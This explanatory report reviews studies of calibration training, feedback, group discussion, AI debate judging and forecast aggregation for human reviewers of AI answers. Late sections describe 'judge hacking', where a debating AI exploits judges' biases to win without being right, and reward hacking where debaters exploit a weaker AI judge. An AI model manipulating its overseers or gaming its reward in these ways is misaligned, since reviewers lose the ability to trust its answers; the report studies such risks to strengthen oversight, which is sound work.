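Dropout was low in the first two years, at 7% and 3%, but the requirement to attempt more than 30 questions excluded many more people. In Year 3, only 97 trained and 116 untrained solo forecasters met it, out of about 290 in each group. If the course discouraged 19 people who would otherwise have met the requirement, which would account for the difference, those 19 would have had to score 1.8 standard deviations worse than the trained people who stayed to cancel out the trained group's lead. That is worse than about 96% of them. In Year 2, almost the same share of each group met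 the requirement, 72% of trained people and 73% of untrained, and the gain was the largest of all. Selective dropout may have inflated some of the results, but it is unlikely to have created them.

The course probably improves accuracy, since trained forecasters did better than untrained ones in two tournaments with very different participants, both of which assigned training at random. How much it would help a new group is much less certain. Karvetski and colleagues call for an experiment, planned in advance, that measures the effect of training on both reasoning and accuracy. If every participant had to answer the same questions, and the researchers reported calibration separately, the experiment would also show whether the course improves people's judgment or only their choice of questions.

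## Does practice with feedback teach people to be calibrated?

Practice can make overconfident people better calibrated, depending on the feedback they get. In most experiments, people who only learned the right answers or received scores stayed just as overconfident. People improved more often after seeing a summary of their own confidence and accuracy. In one recent experiment, they also improved after seeing an AI model's cautious probabilities. In both cases they mainly learned to be less confident in general, which would worsen the calibration of anyone who was already underconfident.

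Suppose only 75% of the chemistry reviewer's 90% answers are right, and her supervisor wants to correct this overconfidence. He could tell her the right answer after each question, score her answers (a wrong answer at 90%, for example, adds 0.81 to her Brier total), summarize how her confidence compares with her accuracy, or show her the probabilities that someone else, perhaps an AI model, gives on the same questions. The tournament's course combined instruction with a short practice test, so the best evidence on each kind of feedback comes from other experiments.

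### Right answers and scores

The reviewer learns little about her calibration from seeing the right answer to one question. If she was 80% confident and turns out to be wrong, she may have been overconfident, or this may be one of the 20% of such answers that a well-calibrated person would get wrong. To find out, she would have to remember dozens of these answers and count how many were wrong. It is easier for her to use the right answers to learn chemistry.

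*The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments* (Baranski and Petrusic, 1994) reports experiments on visual judgments, such as comparing the distances of two lines from a central marker. When the task was difficult, giving people the right answer after each trial improved their resolution but did not affect their calibration.

*Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) reviews some exceptions. In an experiment by Arkes and colleagues, people answered five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who were then told the answers were slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the others were overconfident. In another experiment, telling people the right answers on a vocabulary test made them more overconfident. Stone and Opel suggest that learning the right answers helps when people are surprised by how badly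 they are doing, because the answers then serve as a crude summary of their own performance.

Feedback that included scores did not improve calibration in two experiments by Martin and Mandel (2025), reported in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, even though scores penalise confident mistakes directly. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, argues that scores for teaching need other desirable features besides being proper. Martin and Mandel used a version of the log score designed to be more intuitive. Participants, 610 in one experiment and 871 in the other, chose the larger of two cities and stated their confidence. One group got no feedback. Another learned the right answer each time and their percentage correct after each block. A third also received a score for each answer and, after each block,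 information about their overall over- or underconfidence.

Neither kind of feedback improved calibration. Participants in the third group did learn whether they were overconfident, so their result is also evidence against relying on any personal summary, even a brief one.

### A summary of a person's own confidence and accuracy

The summaries that worked were usually more detailed, and often a person explained them. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions. After each session, a researcher discussed each participant's calibration graph and scores with them for five to ten minutes. Calibration improved considerably, and almost all the improvement came right after the first discussion. A second experiment with only three sessions had a similar result. The researchers never told participants which answers were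 right, so the improvement must have come from the summaries.

Stone and Opel compared giving people a summary of their own calibration with teaching them the subject. They showed 100 slides of artworks to 84 students who knew little about art history. For each slide, the students gave the probability that the work came from the later of two periods. One group then received personal calibration graphs and a few minutes of individual advice, mainly to avoid unjustified extreme probabilities. Another group attended a 30-minute art history lecture and practised on 20 slides. A control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides.

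| Slides and training | Accuracy | Overconfidence (percentage points) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, personal summary | 56% → 58% | 19 → 11 | 0.293 → 0.259 |
| Hard, art history lecture | 57% → 71% | 18 → 18 | 0.287 → 0.233 |
| Hard, no training | 58% → 60% | 19 → 17 | 0.286 → 0.273 |
| Easy, personal summary | 73% → 75% | 4 → −2 | 0.187 → 0.176 |
| Easy, art history lecture | 74% → 81% | 4 → 11 | 0.177 → 0.152 |
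| Easy, no training | 75% → 79% | 5 → 2 | 0.175 → 0.153 |

On the hard slides, overconfidence fell by eight points among students who received the personal summary and by two in the control group (p = .05). All three groups had heard an explanation of calibration before they started, so the graphs and advice had an effect beyond that of the general lesson. Students who received them rarely said 0% or 100% afterwards and mostly gave probabilities between 30% and 70%. But they became no better at telling the periods apart, and their skill score on the hard slides was still −4%.

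The lecture raised the skill score on the hard slides to 7%, the only improvement clearly larger than the control group's. On the easy slides, it raised accuracy by seven points but confidence by about 14, so students became more overconfident. Stone and Opel point out that the lecture presented the features of each period as fairly firm rules, which may have led students to think they could classify almost anything. A briefing on chemistry might likewise improve the reviewer's verdicts while making her trust them too much.

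Feedback about resolution does not seem to replace knowledge of the subject. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992), people made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. According to Stone and Opel, feedback on calibration improved their calibration, but feedback on resolution did not improve anything. A forecaster who learns that her confidence does not separate likely wins from unlikely ones still has to work out how to tell them apart.

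Lower confidence can nevertheless improve people's verdicts if it makes them rely more on a source that is more accurate than they are. Sieck and Arkes asked people to predict whether prospective jurors favoured physician-assisted suicide, and let them consult a statistical equation that was right 77% of the time. People seldom looked at it, predicted less accurately than it did, and were highly overconfident. Showing them the right answers and giving them calibration feedback did not change this in the first two experiments. In the third, an enhanced form of calibration feedback reduced overconfidence, and people relied more on the equation and predicted more accurately. Agarwal's fact-checkers made a similar mistake with GPT-4o's probabilities, so this kind of feedback might help them too.

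### Why about 100 answers?

A summary based on a few answers can easily mislead. Suppose a perfectly calibrated judge always says 75%. Over n questions, the standard error of her observed accuracy is

√(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ n),

which is 9.7 percentage points for 20 questions and 4.3 points for 100. Chance alone would make her look at least 10 points overconfident or underconfident in 44% of 20-question tests, but in only about 3% of 100-question tests. Stone and Opel's students began about 11 points overconfident across all the slides. A summary of 100 answers could usually detect an error of that size, while a summary of 20 would often be too noisy.

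Spread evenly over five confidence levels, 100 answers leave only 20 per level, which gives a rough picture of each. They can support general advice, such as "be less confident", but working out a separate correction for each level would take several hundred. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* also gives 100 or more as the number often needed to estimate one person's miscalibration. Somebody must also be able to mark every answer, and answers that can be marked may be scarce in AI oversight.

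### Automated courses and apps

Software could give personal summaries to many more people than a researcher could coach. In *Automated calibration training for forecasters*, Stone, Luu and colleagues (2023) tested automated individual feedback on forecasts of baseball games and of whether players would lose a round in a modified version of blackjack. Training lowered people's confidence compared with no training, and in the blackjack experiment it also reduced overconfidence and improved calibration.

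In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the app's training took less than 30 minutes and modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and Brier scores. Because the effect was small, the researchers regard the result only as a proof of concept.

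A longer commercial course had a less encouraging result. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024), tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour online course. The course gave analysts repeated calibration tests with feedback and taught them to imagine that their answer was wrong and explain why. It also taught them to compare their confidence with a bet. An analyst who says 80% asks whether she would rather win $1,000 if her answer is right or spin a wheel with an 80% chance of winning $1,000. If she prefers the wheel, she should lower her confidence.

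In the researchers' own tests, the analysts judged statements about city populations true or false, and gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. Their ranges were too narrow before the course and much better calibrated after it. But they were already underconfident about the true-or-false statements, and the course made them more underconfident (p = .003).

After the course, participants were underconfident on the true-or-false statements but still overconfident in their ranges, by at least 14 points judging from the published averages. These errors nearly cancelled out, so average overconfidence across both kinds of question fell from 21 points to 1. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered confidence, whether or not it was too high. The exercise of imagining that an answer is wrong can hardly have any other effect. But there was no control group,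 so practice may explain some of the changes.

The course also based some of its advice on too few answers. It told analysts they were not yet calibrated if their number of correct answers on a 20-question test differed by more than two from the number they expected. A perfectly calibrated judge who always says 75% would fail this check 19% of the time. Someone who always says 85% but is right only 75% of the time would pass it 61% of the time.

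### Do the gains carry over to other questions, and do they last?

Calibration training sometimes helps with new subjects, but it is less reliable when the form or difficulty of the questions changes. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees improved modestly on several related tasks and not at all on two others. Gruetzemacher's students received generic training and then forecast football. The analysts trained on varied general-knowledge questions, and their ranges also improved on questions about city populations. Yet analysts who improved most on the ranges did not tend to improve more on the true-or-false statements, although both tests drew on similar knowledge. If the course had taught them a general skill of judging how sure to be, their gains on the two tests would probably have been correlated.

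Most of this evidence covers short periods. Stone and Opel trained and tested their students in a single two-hour session, and half of the analysts took the second test within about a day of finishing the course. The football forecasts continued for 11 weeks, but an average gain over that time does not show whether the effect weakened.

In the longest follow-up, *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) retested 15 of their former trainees three to twelve months after training. They compared the trainees with 12 untrained people and eight researchers and assistants who knew the literature on overconfidence. Everyone answered 500 questions, such as which of two cities was larger or which of two events happened first. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff classed questions as easy or hard by how far apart the two populations, distances or dates were.

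| Group | Overconfidence (percentage points) | Calibration error | Sensitivity to difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.7 | 0.0118 | 0.37 |
| Trained months earlier | −2.9 | 0.0055 | 0.30 |
| Experts on calibration | −6.8 | 0.0100 | 0.60 |

The trained group had less than half the calibration error of the untrained group. They also claimed certainty in fewer answers (9.6% compared with 22.4%) and were right more often when they did (96% compared with 85%). The lower confidence they had learned therefore seems to have lasted, at least among trainees who agreed to return.

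The last column shows the difference in average confidence between easy and hard questions, divided by the difference in accuracy. A score of 1 would mean confidence rose as much as accuracy when the questions became easier. The trained group did no better than the untrained group on this measure. The trained group may have looked well calibrated partly because they got 67% of the questions right, the same percentage as in their last round of training. On much easier questions, they would probably have been underconfident.

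The experts were more sensitive to difficulty, but all eight were underconfident overall. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, who were both in the expert group, think the experts overcorrected in trying to avoid overconfidence. An overseer who has read about overconfidence could make the same mistake.

### Learning from an AI model's probabilities

An AI model's probabilities can show a learner how cautious to be, even if nobody has first measured how overconfident she is. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, published in November 2026, tested this with 300 novices who judged whether images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer.

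Participants first studied 40 examples. They then gave the probability that each of 100 cells was a blast, seeing the correct answer after each one. In the next phase, they judged another 100 cells and saw an AI model's prediction after each judgment instead of the correct answer. Participants knew that half the cells in each of these two phases were blasts. Finally, they judged 180 cells with no AI and no feedback, and their Brier score determined their chance of a $4 bonus.

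All participants saw predictions from the same model, which was right about 94% of the time, but the researchers randomly varied how the predictions appeared. One group of 100 saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy because it had learned from averaged human probabilities. A second group saw probabilities that the researchers had corrected to match the model's accuracy. More than 80% of these were 10% or lower, or 90% or higher. The third group saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

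Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its calibration error fell from about 0.063 in the first phase to 0.041 in the final test, while the other groups stayed near their starting values of 0.062 and 0.067. The improvement was 0.021 larger than in the group that saw only categories, with a 95% interval of 0.008 to 0.034. A 0.021 reduction in calibration error corresponds to about eight percentage points on the skill scale.

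The third group became slightly more accurate but no better calibrated, which is further evidence that right answers and scores are not enough to teach calibration. Those participants had received 100 correct answers, then 100 predictions that were nearly always correct. After every 50 cells, they also saw what chance of a bonus their Brier score would have earned them.

People who saw the cautious probabilities improved by giving less extreme answers. The researchers estimated the relationship between stated and actual probabilities as

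log-odds that the cell is a blast = a × log-odds of the stated probability + b,

where perfect calibration means a = 1 and b = 0. In this group, a rose from 0.29 to 0.55. Ignoring b, which was small, a stated probability of 90% corresponded to an actual probability of about 65% at first and 77% in the final test. They were still much too extreme, but less so than before.

They did not clearly learn which cells deserved more confidence. Accuracy, which started at 67% to 70%, rose by three or four points in all three groups. Resolution rose by 0.010 in the cautious group, 0.006 more than in the group that saw categories, but that difference could easily be due to chance. After the researchers statistically removed each person's general tendency to be too extreme, the three groups showed similar, very small improvements.

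Participants therefore seem to have copied the model's general level of caution. This fits Li and colleagues' experiment, in which people's confidence moved towards that of the AI they worked with. The model's caution suited novices whose judgements were too extreme, but it might not suit people like the analysts, who were already underconfident about true-or-false statements.

The final test used the same kind of image and came in the same session, which typically lasted less than an hour. It is therefore unknown whether the effect lasts or carries over to other tasks, such as checking written explanations. It is also unknown whether trained pathologists would show it.

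### Good advice now or better judgment later?

The best display for teaching may not be the best one for making decisions. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice and its confidence (high, medium or low) before deciding whether to change their answer. The advice was right on half the puzzles, whereas people in a pilot study solved only about 26% without help.

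Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the researchers made its confidence labels well calibrated, but by only two points when they made the labels misleading. People tended to switch to correct advice labeled high-confidence, but usually kept their own wrong answers when the correct advice was labeled low-confidence.

These labels were much more informative than ordinary calibrated probabilities. In the "calibrated" cases, the AI was always right when its confidence was high and always wrong when it was low, so people could tell from the label whether to follow its advice. A real system that is right on 90% of its high-confidence answers would still mislead people on the other 10%, so its confidence scores would probably produce a smaller gain than the 20 points found here. The calibrated and misleading cases also used different puzzles in a fixed order, so differences in difficulty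 may have affected the comparison.

The experiment did not test whether participants judged better after the AI was gone. The blood-cell experiment did test this, and the well-calibrated display did not help. An organisation could show reviewers cautious probabilities during training and the model's best-calibrated probabilities when they make real decisions. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* recommends that anyone who adjusts the probabilities for teaching should say so and keep the model's calibrated probabilities available.

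## Do people judge better when they discuss the question in a group?

Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project became more accurate when they worked in teams, where members could share news and criticise one another's reasoning for months. People who judged debates between AI systems became more confident, but no more accurate, when they had a short discussion afterwards. The most likely reason for the difference is that the forecasters had new facts to share and the judges did not, although the two settings differed in other ways.

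Calibration feedback mostly makes people less confident and teaches them little about the subject, but colleagues can supply knowledge. If the chemistry reviewer discusses a doubtful answer with two other reviewers, one of them may have noticed a mistake she missed, but she may also persuade them to accept a mistake of her own.

### What a group gains and loses by talking

When several people judge a question separately, their mistakes partly cancel out in the average. How much they cancel depends on how similar the mistakes are. Suppose everyone's errors are equally large, too high as often as too low, and r is the correlation between any two people's errors. The mean squared error of an average of n people's estimates is then

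error of the average = error of one person × [r + (1 − r) ÷ n].

If ten people's errors are unrelated, the average of their estimates has 10% of one person's squared error. But people who read the same newspapers make some of the same mistakes even if they never meet, so a correlation of 0.3 between their errors may be more realistic, which gives 37%. If discussion raised the correlation to 0.5, the figure would be 55%, and each member would have to cut her own squared error by about a third to keep the group's average as accurate as before.

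Mellers and colleagues list other dangers. Members of a team may leave the work to others, suppress doubts to keep the peace or copy whoever spoke first. Groups also tend to neglect facts that only one member knows, which are the ones most worth sharing. But people who talk can pool facts, reasons and effort, and they may try harder when others are watching.

### Alone, with the crowd's numbers, or in a team

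In the tournament's first year, teams had up to 25 members, who could explain their forecasts, criticise each other's and post information on a website. In the second year, the researchers limited teams to 15 members and dropped the condition in which people worked alone but saw the crowd's forecasts. The table gives average Brier scores, halved as before, for people who had not taken a course in forecasting.

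| Forecasters without training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone | 0.220 | 0.200 | 0.155 |
| Year 1, alone but seeing the crowd's forecasts | 0.210 | 0.195 | 0.150 |
| Year 1, in teams | 0.210 | 0.165 | 0.110 |
| Year 2, alone | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Year 2, in teams | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |

In the middle weeks of Year 1, the skill score was 20% for people working alone, 22% for those who saw the crowd's forecasts and 34% for team members. The probability course raised the score of people working alone to only 28%. Team members who had taken the course reached 40%.

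Team members attempted fewer questions than people working alone, so they may have picked ones that suited them. When Mellers and her co-authors compared people on the same questions, teams were still more accurate than people who saw the crowd's forecasts, who in turn were more accurate than people working alone (p < .001 for both). Seeing the crowd's forecasts seems to have helped trained people most. In the last week, it improved trained forecasters' score from 0.145 to 0.115, but untrained forecasters' score only from 0.155 to 0.150. This may be because the course had taught people to average estimates from different sources.

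Those p-values probably overstate the certainty, because the tests seem to treat each team member as a separate observation even though teammates shared information. Year 1 may have had as few as 21 teams. Still, the effect of group work was large enough to remain significant after a correction. If a tenth of the variation in members' scores came from differences between teams, the overall test statistic for Year 1 would fall from 61 to about 18, still far larger than chance would produce.

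### What did the teams do differently?

Members who posted more comments tended to be more accurate, with correlations of about 0.2 in both years. Commenting accounts for only 4% to 5% of the variation in members' scores. People who comment a lot may also simply know or care more about world politics. Mellers and colleagues credit the teams' success to members who gathered and shared news, encouraged one another and discussed the issues.

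The timing of the gains fits this explanation. In four of the five comparisons between people with the same training, teams had a larger lead over people working alone in the last week of a question, when more news would have come out, than in the first. In the fifth, the lead was the same in both weeks. Team members also revised their forecasts slightly more often, but their advantage remained after the researchers allowed for that.

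Besides being able to talk to each other, forecasters in the team condition received extra training in how to insist on good evidence, explain a forecast and criticise constructively. They also saw their team's score, which was the median of the members' scores so that one poor forecaster could not lower it much. An organisation that only opened a chat channel for its reviewers might gain less.

Mellers and colleagues report that group work improved calibration in Year 2 (p = .008), but they report no such effect for Year 1. Group work improved resolution in both years (p < .001).

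Members of a team could also all make the same mistake. On the question about a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea, the best forecasters started near the base rate of 20% and lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. Three weeks before the deadline, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on that question and untrained people working alone scored 0.66, equivalent to forecasting about 15% and 19% throughout. Lowering the estimate was reasonable, since hardly anyone could have foreseen the killing, but averaging the members' forecasts would not have corrected an error they all shared.

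Mellers and her co-authors scored the forecasts of individual group members, and their results show that discussion makes people better forecasters. The argument for independence is about the quality of the combined forecast, so they go too far in concluding that their results strongly contradict its advocates. A reviewer who decides alone after talking to colleagues can expect to benefit from the discussion. An organisation that combines its reviewers' answers also has to consider how much discussion makes their errors alike.

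### A direct test with AI debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested discussion among people judging AI debates in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited people online, told them not to look anything up, and analysed responses from 507 of them. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that many people know little about, such as quantum computers and images of black holes.

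Each participant first stated a general belief, such as whether humans had built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In one pair, the first statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second was that it had only funded research into them. Roughly half the participants began with the wrong general belief.

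Most participants then read a three-round debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, with at most 100 words per turn. In the debate about supersonic flight, the honest debater pointed out that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976. The other argued that nobody can ban aircraft that do not work. Another group talked to a single consultant instead.

After reading a debate and judging again, some participants joined a text chat with other judges. Each group had two to four judges, plus a researcher who posted neutral prompts and ended the chat after 3 to 10 minutes. Other participants discussed the question with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. The table shows the results at each stage.

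| Condition | People | Accuracy: before → after advice → after discussion | Overconfidence in points, same stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% → 48.8% | 6 → 25 |
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% → 57.6% | 17 → 10 |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% → 63.0% → 62.2% | 4 → 3 → 9 |
| Debate, then discussion with two AIs | 105 | 50.5% → 54.3% → 57.1% | 13 → 17 → 19 |

Among the 92 people who only read a debate, 19 switched to the right answer and four switched away from it (p = .028 after correction for the number of tests). But they had started out below chance, and their final score of 57.6% is not clearly above it. They finished nine points ahead of the consultancy group, a lead that would appear by chance about a quarter of the time if the formats were equally good.

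The people who later took part in discussions also provide evidence about debate, because they first read one and judged it alone. Before any discussion, their accuracy rose by 11 points in one condition and 4 in the other. Across all three conditions, the accuracy of 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 switching to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. An imbalance this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. About 10 points is therefore a better estimate of debate's effect in this experiment than the 16 points in the debate-only condition.

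Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate, but the difference could be due to chance. If the benefit carries over to other questions, someone who learns from a debate that Concorde flew passengers can use that fact to check other claims about supersonic aircraft.

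### Discussion made judges surer, not better

Few people changed their minds after talking to other judges. Of the 127 people in the human discussions, six switched to the right answer and seven to the wrong one, so the number who were right fell from 80 to 79. Given the sample size, a true gain of much more than five percentage points is unlikely.

Average confidence nevertheless rose from 66 to 71 during the discussion, and overconfidence tripled from 3 points to 9. Carro and colleagues compare this to consultancy, where confidence rose by 16 points while accuracy fell slightly. A judge may treat the agreement of two colleagues as new evidence, even though they read the same debate and may have made the same mistake.

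As in the COVID-19 experiment, some people may not have used the confidence scale as a probability. If everyone used 0 for a pure guess, which is right half the time, a rating of 66 would mean a probability of 83%. Judges would then have been much more overconfident at every stage than the table suggests. Either way, confidence rose during the discussion but accuracy did not improve.

Judges' confidence after the debate helped identify their better answers. In the debate-only and human-discussion conditions, 61.3% of judgments made before any discussion were right. Accuracy rose to 74% among judgments with confidence of at least 75, and to 75% among those with confidence of at least 85. Only 27.6% of the judgments, or roughly 60, met the higher threshold, and the people who made them were overconfident by at least 10 points on average. Khan's judges did far better at a similar threshold.

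### Would it be better to vote?

Carro and colleagues obtained their highest accuracy for human judges, 65.3%, by combining three judges' answers in a vote weighted by confidence. After the experiments, they formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate and calculated how each group would have voted. Some of these judges came from the discussion conditions, but the calculation used the answers they gave before talking.

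| Verdict of three judges | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 31 of 72 (43.1%) | 45 of 72 (62.5%) |
| Votes weighted by confidence | 33 of 72 (45.8%) | 47 of 72 (65.3%) |

Both gains were statistically significant (p = .028), but they do not show how much voting adds to debate. If three judges make unrelated errors and each is right with probability p, their majority is right with probability

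p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

Individual judges in the three source experiments were right 58.6% of the time after a debate. At that rate, a majority vote of three judges would be right 62.8% of the time, which is almost exactly what the researchers found. Voting was therefore about four percentage points more accurate than a single judge.

The rest of the 19-point gain in the groups' majority votes came from debate, but voting made it look larger, since individuals in these groups improved by 13 points. When judges are right less than half the time, a majority vote is even less accurate than a single judge, so the groups started with lower accuracy than their members.

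Weighting the votes by confidence produced two more correct verdicts out of 72, too few to show that it helps. We also can't conclude that voting is better than discussion, because with 72 groups the 95% interval around voting's 65.3% accuracy runs from about 54% to 76%, which includes the 62.2% accuracy of individuals after discussion.

Voting also strengthened whatever general belief most of the group started with. When that belief was right, the simple majority after the debate was right in 83% of groups, compared with 70% of individuals who held the belief. When it was wrong, the majority was right in 42% of groups, compared with 44% of individuals who held it. Voting therefore doesn't protect reviewers from a misconception they share.

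### Why did forecasters benefit when judges did not?

The simplest explanation is that the judges had little to tell each other. They had all read the same debate, at most 600 words long, and they were not supposed to look anything up. A forecaster, by contrast, could post an article that nobody else on the team had seen.

Judges who read the same transcript could still help one another by pointing out what others had missed. Michael's judges sometimes missed a clear argument from the honest side, which another judge might have noticed. Carro's discussions may have been too short or too polite for that. The participants were strangers who chatted for a few minutes and, unlike the tournament teams, were not trained in how to criticise or scored regularly.

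Lack of time is probably not the whole explanation. Carro and her co-authors cite an experiment by Navajas and colleagues in which one-minute discussions in small groups improved collective accuracy. No experiment has yet separately varied the time judges have, their training and the information they bring to a discussion. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists as open questions whether AI systems would be better aligned if human raters discussed their preferences before giving a rating, or if developers pooled several raters' judgments and weighted them by confidence.

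If discussion helps by giving people new information, an organisation could divide up the checking before its reviewers talk. One reviewer might compare the quotations in an AI's answer with their sources while another repeats the calculations, so that each has something new to report. Each reviewer could also record a private verdict before the discussion. The organisation could then take a vote of independent answers and find out whether discussion improves its reviewers' judgments or only makes them more confident.

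### Conformity in panels of AI judges

Human judges changed their minds too rarely to show whether those in the minority or the majority switch more often, but Carro and colleagues also ran thousands of discussions among AI judges. Most panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and the researchers used prompts to give some copies a false belief about the topic. In panels of three, judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answers during the discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the rates were 54% and 5%.

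Judges in the minority were no more likely to keep their answer when it was correct. In panels of three that did not have to agree, they gave up a correct answer 26% of the time and a wrong one 18% of the time. That difference could be due to chance, but the pattern was similar in panels of seven.

Requiring agreement lowered accuracy from 49% to 44% (p = .022). Part of this drop may come from the scoring, since the researchers counted a panel as wrong if it failed to agree. That happened in about 16 of 386 panels, and only 24 panels went from right to wrong during the discussion.

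Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3% when the panels mixed several AI models and gave each judge a different demographic profile. Minority judges in these mixed panels were more likely to give up wrong answers than right ones. In panels of seven copies of one model, discussion slightly lowered accuracy. The models and the profiles changed together, so either could be responsible for the difference. People on a real review team differ from one another more than copies of one model do, and the human discussions moved judges about equally in both directions. The AI results are therefore more a warning about panels whose members think alike than a prediction of how people will behave.

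### Juries as a defence against manipulation

A debater who knows a judge's biases can win without being right. For instance, it might give a longer explanation because, as Steyvers and colleagues found, people trust those more. Carro and colleagues report that *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) calls this "judge hacking" and argues on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could reduce it.

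Whether a jury helps depends on how common the bias is. Suppose a misleading argument fools 30% of people, and whether it fools one juror is unrelated to whether it fools another. It would then fool a majority of three jurors 22% of the time and a majority of seven 13% of the time. If it fools 60% of people, the figures are 65% and 71%, so a larger jury is worse than a single judge. Voudouris and two co-authors likewise predict that adding jurors will not help when they share a bias. In Carro's panels of identical AI judges, moving from three judges to seven brought no clear improvement, which fits that prediction.

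An AI trained to win debates would tend to find the arguments that fool the most people. A jury therefore needs members who differ in the weaknesses an AI might exploit, which variety in age or profession may not guarantee. Carro's debaters argued for assigned statements and had not practised against these judges. The researchers acknowledge that their results describe how judges cope with ordinary debates, not with the most misleading arguments an AI could find.

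Such practice can make the problem worse. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), AI debaters learned from the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. This reduced reward hacking, where a model earns high scores without doing the task well, compared with the usual training on an AI's feedback. But the researchers still expect debaters to exploit the judge unless further rules restrict them. Neither these researchers nor Carro's team tested a human jury against debaters trained this way.

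A jury also takes more of reviewers' time. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, name biased judgment as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision and limited attention and throughput as another. Three jurors who each read a whole debate take three times as long in total as one, and a ten-minute discussion adds another half hour. In Carro's data, a simple vote raised accuracy by about four points, and discussion added nothing to that. An organisation with few reviewers might therefore keep juries for decisions where a mistake would do serious harm or where it suspects that an AI has learned to exploit individual judges.

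## How should several people's probabilities be combined?

The Good Judgment Project averaged its forecasters' probabilities, gave extra weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then moved the result away from 50%. This last step, known as extremizing, works well when people know different things. Reviewers who have read the same AI answer or the same debate share most of their evidence, so extremizing their average could exaggerate a shared mistake. It is safer to correct each reviewer's usual over- or underconfidence and then take a plain average.

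### From a simple average to an extremized one

Suppose three reviewers give a chemistry answer a 60%, 70% and 80% chance of being right. The mean and the median (the middle value) are both 70%. If the third reviewer had said 99% instead, the mean would rise to about 76% but the median would stay at 70%. The median therefore protects against one careless reviewer, but it also ignores a reviewer who has found something decisive.

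Averaging the log-odds gives more influence to probabilities near 0% or 100%. The log-odds of 60%, 70% and 80% are 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39, and their average is 0.88, or 71% as a probability. Replacing 80% with 99% would raise the result to 88%, because 99% means odds of 99 to 1, while 80% means only 4 to 1. A probability of 100% has infinite log-odds and would outweigh all the others, so this method needs a cap on confidence.

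An organisation can also give some people more weight than others. If the reviewer who said 80% has the best record and counts twice, the average in log-odds becomes 73%. In forecasting, recent estimates can also be given more weight, since older ones may not reflect the latest news. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for ordinary teams in its fourth year, the project used roughly the most recent 20% of forecasts on each question and gave the most accurate forecaster about 16 times the weight of a typical one. Recency matters less when reviewers judge a finished AI answer, because the answer does not change, but a verdict given before the last round of a debate can also be out of date.

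To extremize, the organisation multiplies the average log-odds by a number a that is greater than 1. If p is the averaged probability, the new probability is

pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

With a = 2, the reviewers' 0.88 becomes 1.76, which is 85%. A multiplier below 1 would move the average towards 50% instead.

### Why is the average too cautious?

The extremized 85% is higher than any of the three reviewers' own estimates, but this can be justified because reviewers may have different evidence. Suppose one reviewer checks only an answer's quotations and another checks only its calculations. Suppose also that half of all answers are right, and that each reviewer is well calibrated and always says 75% or 25%, with errors unrelated to the other's. When both say 75%, their average is 75%, but each has evidence that favours the answer by 3 to 1, so the combined odds are 9 to 1, or 90%.

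In this example, each reviewer alone has a Brier score of 0.188, a skill of 25%. Averaging their probabilities raises the skill to 34%, and extremizing by doubling the average log-odds raises it to 40%. When the reviewers disagree, the average is 50%, which is correct, and extremizing does not change it.

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved a general version of this result in *Combining probability forecasts*: a weighted average of differing, well-calibrated forecasts is underconfident. How much to correct the average depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with two experts who predict the toss of a coin that may be biased to any degree. Each has seen one earlier toss land heads, and so gives heads a probability of two thirds. The right combined probability is also two thirds if they saw the same toss, but three quarters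 if they saw different tosses, and the two forecasts are not enough to tell which case applies.

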